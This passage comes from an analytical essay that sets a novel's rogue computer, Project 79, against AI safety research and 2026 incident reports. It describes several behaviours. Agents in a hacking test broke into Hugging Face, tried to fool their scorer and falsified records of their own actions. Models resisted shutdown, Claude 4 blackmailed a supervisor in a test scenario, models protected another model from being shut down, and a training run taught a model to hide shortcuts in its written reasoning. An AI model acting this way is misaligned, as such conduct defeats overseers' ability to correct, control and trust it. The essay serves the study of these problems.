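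The designers could also have made Project 79 too unsure of what people want. A machine with no idea what they want can't pick out an action worth proposing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Their model also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

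Carey raised the more serious difficulty that the machine's model of human wishes may be wrong in a way its uncertainty doesn't cover. In his example, the machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. In one case in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine values the bad gamble at +54. It then takes the gamble whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

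Carey tried several repairs. Forcing the machine to obey the button raises the person's average result to 0.9, until the machine finds a way to avoid the situations where the button works. Making the machine indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if it gains slightly, for example by reusing the button's parts. He concluded that safety should depend on one small, carefully checked component instead of a flawless account of human values. Caidin's designers would have needed something similar, because they didn't foresee where their orders led, and it's hard to believe they would have built the right uncertainty about those orders into the machine.

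*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes another limit of this sort, for machines that infer a person's goal from the person's actions. If an action is the best choice under both the true goal and a false one, seeing even a perfectly rational person take it can't make the machine certain of the true goal. Suppose the action is the only best one under the true goal, but one of two tied for best under the false goal. A machine that began with even odds between the goals would end up only two-thirds sure of the true one.

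### Hypnosis and a machine in one place

The theory can explain why Project 79 would want control of its staff, but not why it used hypnosis. Bostrom was explicit that one can predict a capable agent's intermediate aims but not the particular actions it will take to reach them. Bribery or forged orders would have fitted the theory just as well. The off-switch game implies that hypnotising an overseer makes sense only for a machine that thinks it has nothing to learn from the overseer. A robot unsure of its goal needs the overseer's judgement, which hypnosis would remove. A hypnotised overseer approves everything, so in the example above waiting would be worth 1 instead of 7, no better than acting at once.

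Rand's chance of destroying the machine fits the theory less well. Omohundro expected a chess robot to spread copies of itself, and Bostrom thought advanced software might care little about any particular body because it could copy itself. Project 79 stays in one installation, partly because a computer on this scale would have had nowhere to send a copy in 1968. Even so, a machine clever enough to take over its keepers ought to have dealt with its dependence on a single site before it risked a murder that might fail. The contrivance that del Rey complained of was probably unavoidable, because an opponent that planned as well as the software Bostrom described would have left Rand very little to attack.

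## What AI systems have done with badly stated goals, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used those points as the reward function because it assumed that a boat with a high score would have raced well.

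The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI's mistake, goal misspecification, had led to specification gaming, in which a program satisfies the literal statement of a task while defeating its purpose.

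Google DeepMind (2020) treated the points as a shaping reward, which rewards a system for steps along the way so that it can learn a long task more easily. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward gives each position on the course a value *V* that rises towards the finish, and a boat that moves from *a* to *b* receives *V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*). The boat gains points by going forward, loses them by going back, and earns *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a*) = 0 for a full circle. Rewards for targets that keep reappearing are not potential-based, because a boat can collect them on every lap.

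Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in the same way, with output standing in for sales. The boat is also a good real-life example of Spencer's "big fast moron", since its program had no concept of a race. OpenAI suggested having programs learn from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and hoped that training on many similar games might give them some common sense about the purpose of a race.

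### Agents that knew they were cheating

Language models now have much of the common sense that the boat lacked, but some still cheat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI didn't specifically prompt any model to cheat in its tests for cheating. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds.

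In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs, which the test's makers hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

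Within hours the AI systems found a way to produce the proof without doing the task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them for getting the proof the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have submitted the answer and passed.

METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The model that did most of their analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models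 in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact what they published, although METR says all important redactions were mentioned.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and at least one refused to take part. By contrast, Project 79 as Spencer describes it follows its orders without knowing that its makers would object. A better statement of the task might have stopped the boat from circling, but these agents already knew the rules.

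Like Caidin's Project 79, which takes over the people who could stop its work, the agents tried to get control of the scorer that judged them. Unlike Project 79, some deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that the others could learn something, often because they had concluded that they had already disqualified themselves. Omohundro's chess robot stays on in order to win, but an agent that concludes it has already lost doesn't have that reason.

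### Stopping in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down with work unfinished. Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

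An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown sharply cut resistance in GPT-5 (to 0%) and o3 (to 2%), but only reduced it to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for that last wording, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97%. The article covers Palisade's 2025 results, whereas Thorstad cites a 2026 version of the study. The position of the instruction may explain part of the difference. According to a small replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

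Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the researchers reworded the prompt for three models to say that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it, resistance fell to zero, even when the prompt said that a newer model would replace them. All three also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished.

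BlueDot's replication supports this for one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording in the system prompt and in none of 100 with wording like DeepMind's, though zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But Palisade's prompt already included an instruction to allow a shutdown even if the task was incomplete, and most people would find that clear enough.

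Palisade replied to its critics that ambiguity and survival behaviour couldn't be the whole explanation. It thought reinforcement learning had probably taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, though it said this needed more work. DeepMind's explanation is closer to this than it sounds, since in both accounts the model resists in order to finish the job, and neither requires it to fear being switched off. Spencer says something very similar about Project 79, and Omohundro also expected shutdown resistance to arise this way.

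Thorstad warned against concluding much from one study of one harmless task, especially when most of the trouble after an explicit instruction came from a single model. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They took recordings of agents at work, cut them off partway, inserted a request to stop and observed what a model did next. The model could ask for a check that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption.

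Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, in 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with real software developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never went above 0.3%. These failures include postponing the shutdown or carrying on with the task, which is much milder than what Palisade counted. Confusion caused some of them, including the 18.5% of failures in the developer sessions where the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing. In other cases, models pressed on to finish the task. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it treated the order as a reason to hurry.

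When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. The models that stopped most readily were also the easiest to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake stop requests hidden in files, whereas Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. Caidin's designers had the same problem, and their defences shut out honest programmers as well as saboteurs. A way to verify requests would have only partly solved this, because in the developer sessions about three fifths of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request.

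The closest parallel to Project 79's hypnosis of its staff is a 2025 test by Anthropic, which Thorstad describes. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model blackmailed him. Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. The company said it had not seen such behaviour in real use of Claude (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*).

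### Aims that nobody wrote down

Project 79's makers give it explicit orders, and on Spencer's reading it has no other aims. A language model also receives instructions, but training has already given it tendencies of its own. It can learn the wrong goal during training even if the reward function is correct, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose someone fixes CoastRunners so that only finishing the race earns a reward, but every practice course has a red buoy beside the finishing line. A boat that has learned to head for red buoys earns the same reward as one that has learned to finish the race, so training can't distinguish between them. On a new course with the buoy somewhere else, the first boat will sail skilfully to the wrong place. The reward function is correct, so rereading it won't reveal the problem.

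Palisade's explanation could involve either kind of error. If training rewarded models for finishing a task even when they had ignored an instruction, the reward function was wrong, as it was in the boat race. If the reward was right but training rarely included an order to stop, the models may have learned to finish tasks, although their makers wanted them to follow instructions. We can't tell which happened from how often the models resist shutdown. METR's investigation doesn't settle the question for the Hugging Face agents either, because it didn't cover how their behaviour arose in training. In the novel, by contrast, someone with Project 79's orders and enough patience could, in principle, have worked out what those orders would lead to.

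Rogelberg also reported on a working paper from two University of California campuses, whose results are harder to explain by instructions alone. The researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model, and all seven took steps to protect it without being asked. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human writing about protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Rogelberg doesn't say how often each model did this, so the strength of the tendency is hard to judge. If models did learn it from human writing, that writing may both help and hinder the people who oversee them, because it contains plenty of moral restraint but also a good deal of loyalty to friends against authority.

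### Leaving things out

Unlike Project 79, which reportedly could not lie, the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions. METR found such records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all of the examples it noticed were small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

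A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether the model has taken a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

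Over the same period, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, shortcuts were still mentioned about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

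This one small run doesn't show how often released models take shortcuts without mentioning them. It is still specification gaming, because Google wanted fewer shortcuts but the penalty reduced how often the model mentioned them. A ban on lying like Project 79's wouldn't have prevented it, because the model could avoid mentioning a shortcut without writing anything untrue.
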